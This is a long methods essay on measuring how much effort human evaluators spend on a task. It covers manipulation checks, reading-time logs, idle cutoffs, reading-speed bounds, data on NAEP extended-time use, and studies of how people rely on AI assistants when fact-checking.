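Sigall and Mills started much of this dispute in 1998. As Fayant and colleagues restate their argument, a successful check is unnecessary when an effect has only one plausible explanation, and doesn't rule out the alternatives when there are several. Trafimow illustrates this with pilots who do better in a flight simulator after a task designed to make them more alert. A questionnaire might confirm that they were more alert, but if the task also made them more motivated, motivation could still explain the better flying.

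The same problem arises if readers given an hour read for longer and reject the report more often. They may have found more errors, or the generous limit may have made them suspicious from the start. The reading log would show longer reading in either case, so the critics are right that a manipulation check can't establish why verdicts changed.

Rival explanations are less persuasive when verdicts stayed the same, because there is no change to explain. The remaining worry is that two effects cancelled out. For example, longer reading might reveal more errors while also making readers more forgiving of a report they have worked hard to understand. This is possible, but the two effects would have to be about the same size.

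Fiedler and colleagues recommend a diagnostic check, which measures the intended change and looks for unintended ones. The team with the ten-page report could log reading time and, after the verdict, ask readers how difficult or unreliable they had expected the report to be. If expectations were the same in both groups, suspicion would be a less likely explanation. Trafimow would call the question about expectations a test of a rival explanation, not a manipulation check, but the label makes no practical difference.

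*Making inferential leaps* (2022) goes further and argues that checks are at best uninformative and may weaken the test of a hypothesis. The paper is about hypothetical constructs, such as moods, which researchers can't observe directly. Effort is only partly such a construct. Researchers can't observe attention directly, but a computer can record time spent and searches made, so researchers can establish that these increased without inferring anything about a state of mind.

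Fayant and colleagues also worry that a successful check makes researchers too confident. They asked 101 researchers at a conference to evaluate an abstract about whether a likeable speaker is more persuasive, and half read that a check on likeability had succeeded. These readers were slightly more confident in the conclusion, at 5.1 out of 10 against 4.5 for the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that checks mislead researchers. The survey is good evidence that the researchers at that conference valued checks, since about 78% of all respondents considered one necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment.

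### Asking about effort can change it

Hauser and colleagues object that asking a manipulation check question during an experiment can itself change how participants respond. They cite an experiment in which sorrow lowered people's satisfaction with life, but asking them to describe their feelings first removed the effect. In other experiments they cite, the ease of recalling something affected people's judgements only if they had first rated how easy it was, so the check may have produced the effect.

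Attention checks are the most relevant example for evaluators. Participants who had passed one spent more time on a later test of analytic thinking, and answered more reflectively, than participants who took the test first. Putting an attention check before the ten-page report may therefore cause some of the effort that the study is meant to measure.

This extra effort would probably not be equal across the groups. Readers who already use all of a 5-minute limit can't read for longer, even if the question makes them more conscientious, but readers with an hour can. The question could therefore lead more people to read for the full hour, and produce a difference in verdicts that the larger budget alone would not have produced. This may be useful to a researcher who wants to know what an hour of reading does, but it misleads the manager, because her own readers will get the hour without the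 question.

Recording behaviour avoids interrupting evaluators with questions. Hauser and colleagues recommend measures that participants don't notice, and continuous recordings that start before the manipulation and run until the end. Software can log how long a reader keeps a page open. When the evaluator is a language model, software can measure how much text the model generates while reasoning. This leaves the prompt unchanged, so the measurement can't affect the verdict.

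People may still behave differently if they know they are being recorded, and researchers often have to tell them. Hauser and colleagues discuss experiments on whether holding a pen between the teeth, which forces a smile, makes cartoons seem funnier. A large replication used a video camera to check that participants followed the instructions, and found no effect. A later experiment found the effect only without a camera, but the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, so it is still unclear whether the camera explains the replication's null result. An evaluator who knows their reading is being logged might likewise read more carefully, or leave the page open for longer.

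### What evaluators say about their own effort

The easiest check is to ask evaluators how carefully they worked. Hauser and colleagues point out that people answer such questions partly by working out what the researcher expects. Someone who isn't frightened by a film may report fear because the film was obviously meant to be frightening.

For evaluator effort, this bias could defeat the purpose of the check. Readers given an hour, and perhaps paid for it, know that the researcher expects thorough work. If they stop after 14 minutes but rate their effort at 6 out of 7, while readers given less time rate theirs at 5, the check will appear to succeed even though reading time did not rise. In the earlier calculation, the researcher would then be 83% confident that longer reading makes no difference, when the right figure is 50%. Without any check, the researcher would be 63% confident, so a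 bad check is worse than none here.

The bias can also go the other way. A reader who used all of a 5-minute limit may feel she did everything possible and give herself the highest rating, while one who left 46 minutes unused may feel slightly guilty and rate herself lower. The ratings would then be lower in the group that read for longer. Readers may also infer their effort from their verdict. For example, someone who has just rejected a report may conclude that he must have studied it closely.

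Self-reports are more useful for facts that a log can't record. A reader can say whether she printed the report, took a phone call with the page open, or knew what her time limit was. These specific questions leave less room for a flattering answer than asking readers to rate their own thoroughness, although people can still forget or lie.

Some signs of low effort are visible in the verdicts themselves. Hauser and colleagues, for example, mention participants who give the same number on every scale. An evaluator who gives every criterion in a rubric a 4 may not have considered each one separately, but the work may also deserve a 4 on each.

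### When to run the check

Researchers can run a check in a separate pilot, on a random subsample of evaluators, during the task or after the verdict, and each option protects against a different problem.

| Placement | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pilot | Questions cannot affect verdicts in the main study | Uptake may differ in the main study |
| Random subsample | Comparison with the other evaluators shows whether the check changed verdicts | It takes many evaluators to detect a change |
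| During the task | The measurement covers effort as it happens | Questions interrupt, and visible recording may alter behaviour |
| After the verdict | Questions cannot affect that verdict | Evaluators forget, and the verdict may colour their answers |

Hauser and colleagues prefer a pilot with people like those in the main study, shortly before it begins. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?* used separate pilots for a practical reason. Including the checks in the main questionnaire had made the procedure so long that it tired participants. Fatigue is a bigger problem in a study of effort, because the check uses up some of the effort that would otherwise go into the evaluation.

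However, a pilot is less reliable for effort than for materials such as a sad film, because effort depends heavily on circumstances. Mutz and Pemantle cite work on a standard task for keeping people's minds busy, which had the intended effect only when participants were already tired from earlier experiments in the same session. Similarly, readers might spend the full hour on one report in a pilot but only fifteen minutes on their sixth report of the day in the main study. The pilot should match the main study's pay, materials and session length, and researchers should still keep a log during the main study.

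To find out whether a check changes verdicts, researchers can give it to a random half of the evaluators at each budget. Hauser and colleagues call this design extremely rare. Of the 204 articles with manipulation checks they found in five psychology journals, 180 used a verbal check that always came at the same point. The design also needs a large sample. With two budgets, each with and without the check, and 100 evaluators in each of the four groups, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for the check's effect at one budget and about 20 points for the difference between its effects at the two budgets. If a smaller study finds no effect, that is only weak evidence that the check doesn't change verdicts.

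Asking after the verdict is simpler, and Mutz and Pemantle know of nobody who thinks it harms a study. That is reasonable when each person gives one verdict. But evaluators often judge many items in a row, and once they have been asked about the first, they know what the researcher is checking when they judge the rest. Researchers could instead ask once, after the last verdict, but the answer would be poor evidence about the earlier items, because attention varies a good deal within a session. In a survey with four attention checks, the correlations between passing one and passing another were only 0.38 to 0.46.

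## Measuring time on task and how much was read

Time is the easiest kind of effort to record, and the best-documented case of people leaving time unused comes from American schools. In 2017, students first took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that tracks what students across the United States know, on tablets, which recorded the time of each action. Eighth-graders, mostly aged 13 or 14, had 30 minutes for each block of mathematics questions. Many students with disabilities were allowed *extended time* of up to 90 minutes.

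Witmer, Lovett and Buzick (2022) found in *Extended Time Accommodations on the 2017 NAEP Grade 8 Mathematics Test* that most students with special education plans were eligible for extended time, but most of those eligible took no extra time. Nearly 60% of students with disabilities were eligible, and only 28.7% of those used the extension, according to MSUToday's *Do students use extended-time testing accommodations?* (2023), an article from Witmer's university.

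In *Running Out of Time*, Ogut, Circi and colleagues (2025) analysed logs from about 28,000 students who took one block of the test and got almost the same result. About 72% of the students with disabilities who had extended time never went past 30 minutes, so they used none of the extension. The abstract describes them only as not having used it fully.

Students with disabilities who had extended time spent an average of 27.5 minutes on the block, compared with 23.3 minutes for those without it. Their limit was 60 minutes higher, but they worked only about 4 minutes longer. Part of that difference may reflect which students get extended time, because schools don't grant it at random. About 24% of all students without extended time were still working on a question when their 30 minutes ran out, compared with 1.4% of students who had it. Most students with extended time didn't need the extra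 minutes or didn't want them.

Early pace gives some warning of who will run out of time. Students who ran out had spent 13.7 minutes on their first ten visits to questions, compared with 9.7 minutes for the rest. A model based mainly on these early actions flagged 83% of the students who later ran out, but more than half of the students it flagged finished within the limit. A research team could use early pace to decide which evaluators to offer more time, but many of the evaluators selected this way wouldn't need it.

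Students who stopped early had not always finished. Among students with disabilities who had extended time, 7.7% left one or more questions in the block blank, but only 1.4% were still working when time ran out, so most of those who left blanks presumably gave up with time left. Teachers College's *Research Question 1*, a summary by Witmer, Lovett and Buzick's team, points to motivation as one reason. Students who thought the test unimportant were less likely to use their extra time, and fourth-graders, who reported trying harder, used it more often than eighth-graders. NAEP has little consequence for the students who take it, so, like evaluators on a fixed fee, they may have little reason to keep working.

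### Comparing those who used the extension with those who didn't

In *Extended Time Accommodation and the Academic, Behavioral, and Psychological Outcomes of Students* (2024), Wei and Zhang compared three groups of eighth-graders with learning disabilities: those who used extended time, those who had it but didn't use it, and those who didn't have it. Students who used it scored highest, and students who had it but didn't use it scored lowest. Students decided for themselves whether to use the extra time, so this pattern could appear even if the time had no effect on scores.

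Figures from Ogut, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Universal by Design*, make this easy to see.

| Students with disabilities | Number | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Had extended time and used it | 530 | 6.57 |
| Had extended time and didn't use it | 1,140 | 5.22 |
| Everyone with extended time | 1,670 | 5.65 |
| Did not have extended time | 1,120 | 5.84 |

The third row is the weighted average of the two rows above it, and it is slightly lower than the score of students without the extension. The table could look like this even if extended time changed nobody's score, provided stronger students were more likely to stay.

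Stronger students are probably more likely to stay. A student who can't answer the remaining questions gains little by staying, so low ability can cause both a low score and an unused extension. A motivated student may stay longer and work better throughout. Ogut, Yin and colleagues tried to correct for such differences by reweighting the students to make users and non-users of the extra time similar in age, sex, ethnicity, parents' education and other recorded characteristics. Users were still about 4 percentage points more likely to get a given question right. But the researchers didn't adjust for earlier mathematics results or motivation, which are the most likely explanations for the remaining gap.

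The logs allow a better test because they show when each student earned points. According to Teachers College's *Takeaways*, most students who used extra time earned no additional points during it. For these students, work after minute 30 can't explain a higher score, although knowing they had more time may have helped them work calmly before then.

Permission to take extra time may itself have had an effect. In *What We are Learning from NAEP Data About Use of Extended Time* (2024), an interview from IES, the research institute of the US Department of Education, Wei says that students with extended time reported more interest in mathematics and more enjoyment of it, even if they didn't use the extra time. They also reported less time pressure. Schools that grant more extensions may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the permission caused the interest. If it did, a larger time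 budget can affect people who spend no more time, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

### From elapsed time to active time

*Universal by Design* counts a student as a user of extended time if more than 30 minutes passed between the student's first and last actions in the block. This measure, *elapsed time*, is simple to compute, but it includes idle time. A student who sits idle until minute 31 and then presses a key therefore counts as a user, while a student who works without a pause for 29 minutes does not.

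*Active time* leaves out periods when a person seems to have stopped working. Logs usually record scrolls, clicks and key presses, so researchers have to infer idleness from the gaps between them. Suppose someone opens the ten-page report at 10:00 and submits a verdict at 10:41. The log has gaps of 2, 6 and 19 minutes, and every other gap is half a minute or less. If researchers drop every gap longer than some cutoff, the measured active time depends heavily on the cutoff.

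| Longest gap that counts as work | Active time |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 41 minutes |

Lee (2018) notes that online learning systems keep a session going for as long as the browser window is open, and that researchers often discard times above a threshold, which varies from 10 to 60 minutes across studies. Lee cites *Penetrating the Black Box of Time-on-task Estimation* (Kovanovic, Gasevic and colleagues, 2015), which reports experiments where the choice of threshold affected the later analysis. *Fine-Grained Versus Coarse-Grained Data for Estimating Time-on-Task in Learning Programming* suggests that some contradictory findings may come from differences in how researchers measured time.

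A sensible cutoff depends on how long someone can read without touching anything. If a screen holds 400 words, an average reader needs about 1.7 minutes for it and a slow one about 2.3, so a three-minute cutoff would keep most of the careful reading that a one-minute cutoff would delete. *Attention Span For Personalisation* (2016) suggests crediting a user with 5 seconds of engagement after each event, or 10 seconds if the page is dense with text. That may work for a news site, but it would miss most of the time an evaluator spends on a full screen. *Time-on-Task Estimation with Log-Normal Mixture Model* (Rushkin, 2018) instead fits a statistical model to the gaps between events and allows for differences between users. A team should choose its method before seeing the verdicts and report how the result changes under one or two others.

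Elapsed time is especially misleading in an effort-escalation study because only a long time limit leaves room for long breaks. Suppose every evaluator reads for 12 minutes, whether the limit is 15 minutes or 60, and one in five of those with the 60-minute limit also takes a 30-minute break with the page open. Average elapsed time is then 12 minutes under the 15-minute limit and 18 minutes under the 60-minute limit. A manipulation check based on elapsed time would wrongly indicate that evaluators used the extra time to read.

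Removing idle spells can also cause errors, because an evaluator who switches to another tab may be checking one of the report's sources or watching a video, and the report's log looks the same in both cases. *Contextualized Logging of On-Task and Off-Task Behaviours During Learning* (2023) describes a system that lets people inspect and annotate their recorded activity after a session. Its trial data supported the assumption that people switch to other media for diverse reasons. An evaluator could similarly label a 6-minute gap as "looked up a reference" or "made coffee".

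Printing makes reading time even harder to measure. If an evaluator prints the report and reads it on paper, the software records a visit of a few seconds followed by a long period of no activity. If the software also records the print command, researchers at least know which times are unreliable.

### What reading speed rules out

Someone who reads *r* words per minute and spends *t* minutes on a document of *W* words can read at most *rt*/*W* of it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most reading between 175 and 300. At the average speed, someone can read 952 words in four minutes, or about 16% of a 6,000-word document.

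| Type of reading | Words per minute | Share of 6,000 words in 4 minutes | Time for all 6,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning for a test | 200 | 13% | 30 minutes |
| Average for non-fiction | 238 | 16% | 25 minutes |
| Fast end of the normal range | 300 | 20% | 20 minutes |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 43% | 9 minutes |
| Laboratory maximum | 800 | 53% | 7.5 minutes |

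The figures for learning, skimming and scanning are estimates by Carver, an earlier researcher who thought that readers switch between distinct speeds. Brysbaert finds evidence of such a switch only between reading and scanning, so the skimming figure is only a rough guide. The laboratory maximum comes from Center for Educational Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*, which cites an experiment that showed words one at a time in the same place so that readers didn't need to move their eyes.

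If the ten-page report has 6,000 words, a reader who stops after 14 minutes has read about 56% of it at the average speed and 70% at the fast end of the normal range. Even the full 15 minutes would be too short to read the whole report at either speed.

The calculation probably overstates how much evaluators read. Brysbaert excluded studies of proofreading and of studying for facts, which are closer to evaluation than ordinary reading. People also read difficult texts more slowly than easy ones (182 versus 262 words per minute in one experiment he cites). And evaluators have to spend some of the time checking claims and deciding on a verdict.

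The bound can rule out a full reading of the document but can't confirm one. Brysbaert describes an experiment in which students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter under observation in a laboratory, while others took 69 minutes at home, and both groups did equally well on a quiz. The comparison isn't perfect, because the students at home recorded their own times and took the quiz later, but the extra 35 minutes don't seem to have improved their understanding. Evaluators who work from home may also log extra time that doesn't improve their understanding.

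Readers spend some of that time thinking about other things. In another experiment that Brysbaert cites, people read sentence by sentence and were sometimes asked whether their mind had just wandered. With difficult texts, they said it had 42% of the time. Readers spent about a second longer on a sentence when their mind wandered, and they were less likely to answer a question about it correctly. A longer reading time can therefore mean less attention, and these lapses are too short for an idle cutoff to remove.

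The bound also helps to check very fast evaluators. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six dimensions. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Reading 900 words in 108 seconds requires a speed of 500 words per minute, even with no time spent on rating, whereas most adults read fiction at 200 to 320. The researchers kept one very fast annotator's data because this person was a professional reader with a steady pace. A steady pace is good evidence that the annotator didn't start rushing halfway through, but it doesn't rule out skimming all 60 pairs. A short reading test with comprehension questions would have better shown whether the annotator could read that fast.

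Skimming isn't necessarily a fault. Yang and colleagues told their lawyers that most evaluations didn't require reading a long document completely. At 500 words per page, 100 pages would take about three and a half hours to read. The median time for choosing between two pieces, 1.92 minutes, is enough to read about 460 words. A lawyer who knows which clause matters can search for it and check it in that time, while another might spend the same two minutes on the introduction. Researchers need to know what each lawyer looked at to tell them apart.

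### Which parts the evaluator saw

Time per page is the most useful addition to total time. *A Method to Support Difficult Re-finding Tasks* (2016), a paper on helping people find documents they have seen before, calculates coverage as the number of pages a person has read divided by the number in the document. Researchers still have to decide what counts as reading a page. At 600 words per page, a fast reader needs two minutes for each page of the report. Researchers could count a page as read if the person actively spent at least two minutes on it, skimmed if they spent between 20 seconds and two minutes, and skipped if they spent less than 20 seconds.

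Suppose two readers each spend 14 minutes on a ten-page report. One spends two minutes on each of the first seven pages and never opens the rest. The other spends 84 seconds on every page. If the serious error is in a table on page 8, only the second reader could find it, even if 84 seconds is too short to read a page in full. A team that knows where an error is should look at the time spent on that page, because total time doesn't show whether a reader opened it.

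Students divide their time just as unevenly. Digital Promise's *Making Extended Time Work for All Students* (2025) reports that some students with learning disabilities rush through the mathematics test, some spend a long time on the beginning and fade later, and some work methodically but need more time. Extended time mainly helped those who were already working thoroughly.

If the document is one long web page, software can record scroll position instead. *Scroll depth* is the lowest point that has appeared on the screen, as a share of the document's height. *Attention Span For Personalisation* treats a depth of 100% as a sign that a user is likely to have read the whole article. This is often wrong for evaluators, especially if they all have to scroll to a submit button at the bottom to finish. Logging how long each part of the text stays on the screen is better because it gives a measure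 close to time per page.

Collapsed sections give a clearer record, because an evaluator who never clicks to open the appendix hasn't read it there. But having to click probably makes evaluators less likely to read the appendix, which would reduce the effort being measured.

Revisits give some evidence of how a person is reading. *Is Log-Traced Engagement Enough?* (2026) cites earlier findings that highlights, notes, bookmarks and jumps between pages can indicate active engagement with a text, while moving through it in order can reflect uncritical reading. A reader who goes from a claim in the report's summary to the table on page 8 and back is probably checking the claim. Wei and Zhang found that students who used extended time returned to questions more often than students who performed equally well without it. But people also turn back when they have lost track of the argument, so a count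 of revisits is weak evidence unless the log shows which pages the reader moved between.

### Very long and very short times

A few extreme values can distort average times, so researchers often adjust them. For instance, *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), a study of how people write captions when a human or an AI will evaluate them, *winsorised* writing times at the 5th and 95th percentiles. It replaced every value below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the value at that percentile.

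Winsorising reading times is reasonable when extreme values are mistakes. In an effort-escalation study, though, the longest times may belong to the few people who used the extra time. Suppose 4% of readers given an hour read for all of it and the rest stop at minute 12. The average reading time is 13.9 minutes. Winsorising at the 95th percentile lowers it to exactly 12 and removes any sign that some readers used the full hour. It is safer to check the log of each long session to see whether the reader kept scrolling.

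*Characterizing Reading Time on Enterprise Emails* (2020) ignores emails that were open for less than a second, because nobody is likely to have read them. A team can do the same when measuring how long reading takes, but it should keep the short times when checking whether evaluators used the time they were given. Deleting them would remove the people who made the least effort and make it look as if evaluators used more of their time than they did.

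### Judges who chose in under eleven seconds

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (April 2026) logged judges' time on task and whether they expanded the texts, which they seldom did. The texts were opinion pieces by 21 people who could all use the same AI chatbot. About half of them had seen a warning that a detection tool would scan their work. The 251 judges made 1,999 choices in total, each time picking which of two pieces was "written by a human". Since every writer had the chatbot, the experiment tested whether judges could tell warned writers from unwarned ones, not whether they could spot AI assistance. Judges saw 150 words of each piece and had to wait 10 seconds before choosing.

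In 76.3% of responses, the judge opened neither full text. In the remaining 474 or so, judges opened both texts about 382 times and only one text about 92 times. Among those 92, they chose the warned writer 59 times and the unwarned writer 33 times. At the rate for the whole study, they would have chosen the warned writer about 50 times, so the apparent effect of opening one text comes from about nine responses. When judges opened both texts, their choices matched the overall rate almost exactly, which makes it more likely that the apparent effect is due to chance.

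The fastest quarter of responses took less than 10.6 seconds, so those judges chose within about half a second of the end of the wait. An average reader gets through 42 words in 10.6 seconds, and a reader at the laboratory maximum gets through 141. The two previews together had 300 words, so these judges can't have read both. They split almost evenly between the two writers, as they would if they were guessing. In the three slower quarters, judges chose the warned writer 55% to 57% of the time.

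The researcher also repeated the main analysis with only the 1,415 responses that took more than 12 seconds, and the share for the warned writer rose from 54.1% to 56.5%. This suggests that responses without much reading had diluted the result, but it doesn't show that longer reading changed judges' minds, because they chose how long to look. The log is also harder to use because every response time includes the forced 10-second wait.

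### What eye tracking adds

Software can log what is on the screen, but only an eye tracker can record where on the screen someone looks. In *Getting the Most from Eye-Tracking*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2023) used an eye tracker to test how well browser logs can replace one. They estimated how long each user read each message and whether the user read it in detail, skimmed it or skipped it. Reading times were off by about 46% when estimated by applying simple rules to the logs, and by 27% when estimated by a neural network using the same kind of data.

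An error of 27% is serious when measuring one reader's time, because an estimate of 10 minutes on a section could easily be 7 or 13 in reality. When researchers compare the averages of two large groups, errors in both directions mostly cancel. The comparison is still biased if an error is more common in one group, for example if readers given an hour more often leave pages open without reading them.

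Eye tracking needs extra equipment and can cause reactivity, so a team could track only a small random sample at each budget and use the results to choose the idle cutoff and page thresholds for everyone else. The tracking would detect a reader who is on the phone with the report open, but it would be much less reliable at detecting one whose eyes keep moving along the lines while she thinks about something else.

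## Records of search, tool use and AI assistance

A reading log for the ten-page report is blank while the reader searches the web or questions an AI assistant. When a larger budget consists of tools like these, researchers need a *tool trace*, a process trace of what the evaluator asked for, what came back and what the evaluator did with it. For every search or request, the trace should contain:

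- the exact query and the time
- the result that the evaluator opened, with a copy of its text, because web pages and AI answers change
- how long the result was on the screen
- whether the result concerns the claim under judgement
- the evaluator's verdict before and after

Software can record most of an evaluator's searches, tool use and AI assistance. Someone has to judge whether a result is relevant by comparing it with the claim, preferably without knowing the evaluator's verdict. The study also has to ask for the evaluator's initial verdict before they use the tool, or there will be no record of it.

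The more of these entries a study has, the stronger the conclusion it can draw about tool use.

| Grade of evidence | What the records must contain | What may still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool offered | The tool was switched on for this evaluator | The evaluator never used it |
| Tool called | A query or request | The evaluator ignored the answer |
| Result read | A result on the screen for long enough to read | The result had nothing to do with the claim |
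| Result relevant | Text that supports or contradicts the claim | The evaluator misunderstood or dismissed it |
| Result used | A change in verdict or confidence that fits the result | Something else caused the change |

An evaluator can find the answer in a list of search results without opening any of them. The trace should therefore include the text of that list, and researchers shouldn't take unopened results as proof that the evaluator read nothing.

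### Ten calls that check nothing

Suppose the ten-page report recommends reminder letters because, according to page 6, a trial found that they cut missed hospital appointments by 38%. The trial's published paper gives 3.8%. The following traces are invented examples from two readers who are both inclined to accept the report.

| Reader and calls | Query or request | Result and time on screen | Does it concern the 38%? |
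|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1–3 | "Missed hospital appointments", in three wordings | Lists of results, 3 seconds each | Only the general topic |
| A, 4–5 | The hospital's name | Its home page, 4 and 6 seconds | No |
| A, 6–8 | AI summaries of pages 1, 2 and 3 | The summaries, 5 seconds each | No |
| A, 9 | "Is this a good report?" | "Yes, it is clear and well structured", 8 seconds | No |
| A, 10 | The trial's title | A list of results without figures, 2 seconds | The query does, but the list doesn't |
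| B, 1 | The trial's title | The published paper, 140 seconds | Yes, it gives 3.8% |
| B, 2 | The trial's title and "correction" | The journal's page for the paper, 35 seconds | Yes, it lists no correction |

Reader A accepted the report and reader B rejected it. Reader A made five times as many calls but spent only 44 seconds on the results, none of which were relevant to the figure. Reader B found the true figure in the paper, then confirmed that the journal hadn't later corrected it to 38%.

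If the paper had confirmed the 38%, reader B might have made the same two calls and accepted the report, and the check would have been just as good. Researchers therefore shouldn't require a changed verdict to count a result as used. A change in confidence can also suggest that the result mattered. Neither kind of change is conclusive, because reader B might have noticed a different error in the report between the two calls.

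### Nine forms of help with fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine forms of AI assistance with no assistance. The Google DeepMind team asked online workers whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. Workers in every condition could search the web themselves. The assistant was a language model that split a sentence into factual claims, searched for each one, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a judgement with a confidence level.

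Working alone, the AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average unassisted rater. People had more to contribute on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, because it was right on only 60.5% of them. The researchers ran ten experiments, each with a separate group, averaging about 72 raters per group. One group had no assistance, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw a "debate", which was two outputs containing arguments for opposite judgements. The table gives accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

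| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | Similar to no assistance | Similar to no assistance |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | Similar to no assistance | Similar to no assistance |

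The 45% was calculated from the paper's other figures. The remaining five forms of assistance, like the one with reasoning and judgements, gave slightly higher accuracy than no assistance, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

Across the whole set, only search results with evidence gave a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.023). The p-value overstates the evidence because the researchers compared nine forms of assistance with the same baseline. If none had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value this low could be as high as 19%. In a later round with more practised raters, the same form of assistance gave no significant benefit.

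### Did the raters ignore the search results?

Whether the AI was right or wrong, raters who saw only search results, or a debate, did about as well as unassisted raters. Jain and colleagues say raters may have "just ignored them". If so, the experiment doesn't show how much either form of assistance would help someone who read it.

The researchers' appendix on time per task makes it less likely that raters ignored the search results. Raters took longer with every form of assistance than without any, and longest with search results alone. The researchers suggest that raters may have read the results carefully when they had nothing else from the assistant to read.

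Assisted raters spent some of the extra time rating how helpful the assistance was, and they could also leave a comment about it. These steps would add time in all nine assisted groups, so they don't explain why search results took the longest. Many raters probably did look at the results but gained little from them. Raters could already search the web, so the assistant's results may have replaced the ones they would have found themselves.

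It is more plausible that raters ignored much of the debate. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest form of assistance, yet raters spent less time per task with it than with search results alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that the amount of text may have made raters disengage.

The statistics for search results when the AI was right are also inconsistent. The paper reports a coefficient of 0.25, a standard error of 0.172 and a p-value of 0.948. The first two figures imply a p-value of about 0.15, so at least one of the three must be wrong. If the coefficient is correct, search results may have helped a little, and there is less reason to think that raters ignored them.

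The times show that search results changed what raters did, but they don't show whether raters read the results. The assistant's output had drop-down menus, and in the full version raters had to expand each query to see its results. The paper doesn't report which menus raters expanded or which links they opened. A log of these clicks would show who looked at the results, and a log of the raters' own searches would show whether the assistant's results replaced them. If raters had also given a provisional judgement before the results appeared, the researchers could have seen who changed their mind afterwards.

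### Using an assistant without checking

An evaluator *uses* an assistant by consulting it and *relies* on it by letting its verdict determine their own. Someone who asks the assistant for a verdict and copies it has used part of the budget, which counts as uptake, but hasn't checked anything.

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements, for example, were right more often than unassisted raters when the AI was right, and much less often when it was wrong. Their judgements matched the AI's on about 74% of the sentences, compared with about 58% for unassisted raters, if every wrong answer to a sentence that the AI misjudged counts as a match. Overall accuracy differed by only 2.5 points because the benefits and harms largely cancelled out. Practice didn't solve the problem. In the later round, raters who also saw the AI's confidence were right on 70.0% of the sentences, compared with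 74.1% for unassisted raters.

In an effort-escalation study, verdicts can look settled because readers copied them from an assistant. Suppose three groups of readers may ask an assistant up to 5, 15 or 60 questions about the ten-page report. If everyone first asks whether the report is acceptable and copies the answer, the verdicts will be the same in all three groups, even if some readers go on to ask dozens of other questions. The log would show rising use and stable verdicts, but the verdicts would be no more reliable than the assistant's first answer.

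Researchers can best detect copying by comparing how often assisted and unassisted evaluators make the same mistake as the assistant on items it gets wrong. This requires items with known answers. Without them, researchers can check whether evaluators opened any source between seeing the assistant's verdict and giving their own. Asking evaluators for a provisional verdict before they see the assistant's would show who switched to its view, but it may also change their behaviour. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it.

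People can also produce good work with little effort if they use an assistant heavily. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem, some of them with an AI assistant. The researchers divided those with the assistant into four groups by how much help they got from it and how engaged they were. People who got a lot of help tended to produce good solutions even if they weren't very engaged. Everyone then answered questions about the task without the assistant, and only those who had combined heavy AI use with sustained effort scored substantially higher.

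Participants chose how to work, so the comparison doesn't prove that effort caused the higher scores. It still suggests that researchers should measure an evaluator's own effort separately from AI use, even when the verdicts are good.

### Online research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Evaluators who do their own research can still end up more confident in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants estimated the probability of each question's two possible answers, saw GPT-4's answer, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly.

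Research made participants more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. Their final accuracy was 74%, compared with 73% in a group that also received AI-written suggestions for what to research. They would have done about as well by copying the AI every time. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, though with only ten people this could be due to who happened to take part.

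Participants did the research and recorded their screens, so an unused budget is unlikely to explain these results. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Similarly, a reader who confirms that the reminder-letter trial took place may trust the 38% figure more, even though the trial's existence is not evidence of the size of the effect.

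Researchers could use the recordings to test that explanation. The recordings show participants' searches and the pages they opened. Participants were also told to move a probability slider whenever they learned something that substantially changed their view, so a researcher can see what someone was reading just before their confidence changed.

The video recordings are also hard to analyse. At 20 minutes per question, 106 people answering 48 questions would produce about 1,700 hours of video. The researchers tried to convert the recordings automatically into lists of timed events and visited pages, and annotated three videos by hand as test cases. Their main results use only the probability estimates, so it remains unclear which kinds of search raised participants' confidence. A browser log of queries, pages and slider movements would have been much easier to analyse.

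### What the length of a conversation shows

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about four questions each. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations to find out why.

| What happened in the conversation | Number |
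|---|---|
| The participant exposed contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer and didn't clearly contradict itself later | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful from the model | 6 |
| Other explanations, such as apparently selecting the wrong option by mistake | 6 |

The transcripts support crediting 40 of the 72 participants with catching the model's mistake, though a researcher who looked only at the final answers might have credited all 72. In the 20 conversations where the model supported the right answer, participants may have copied it.

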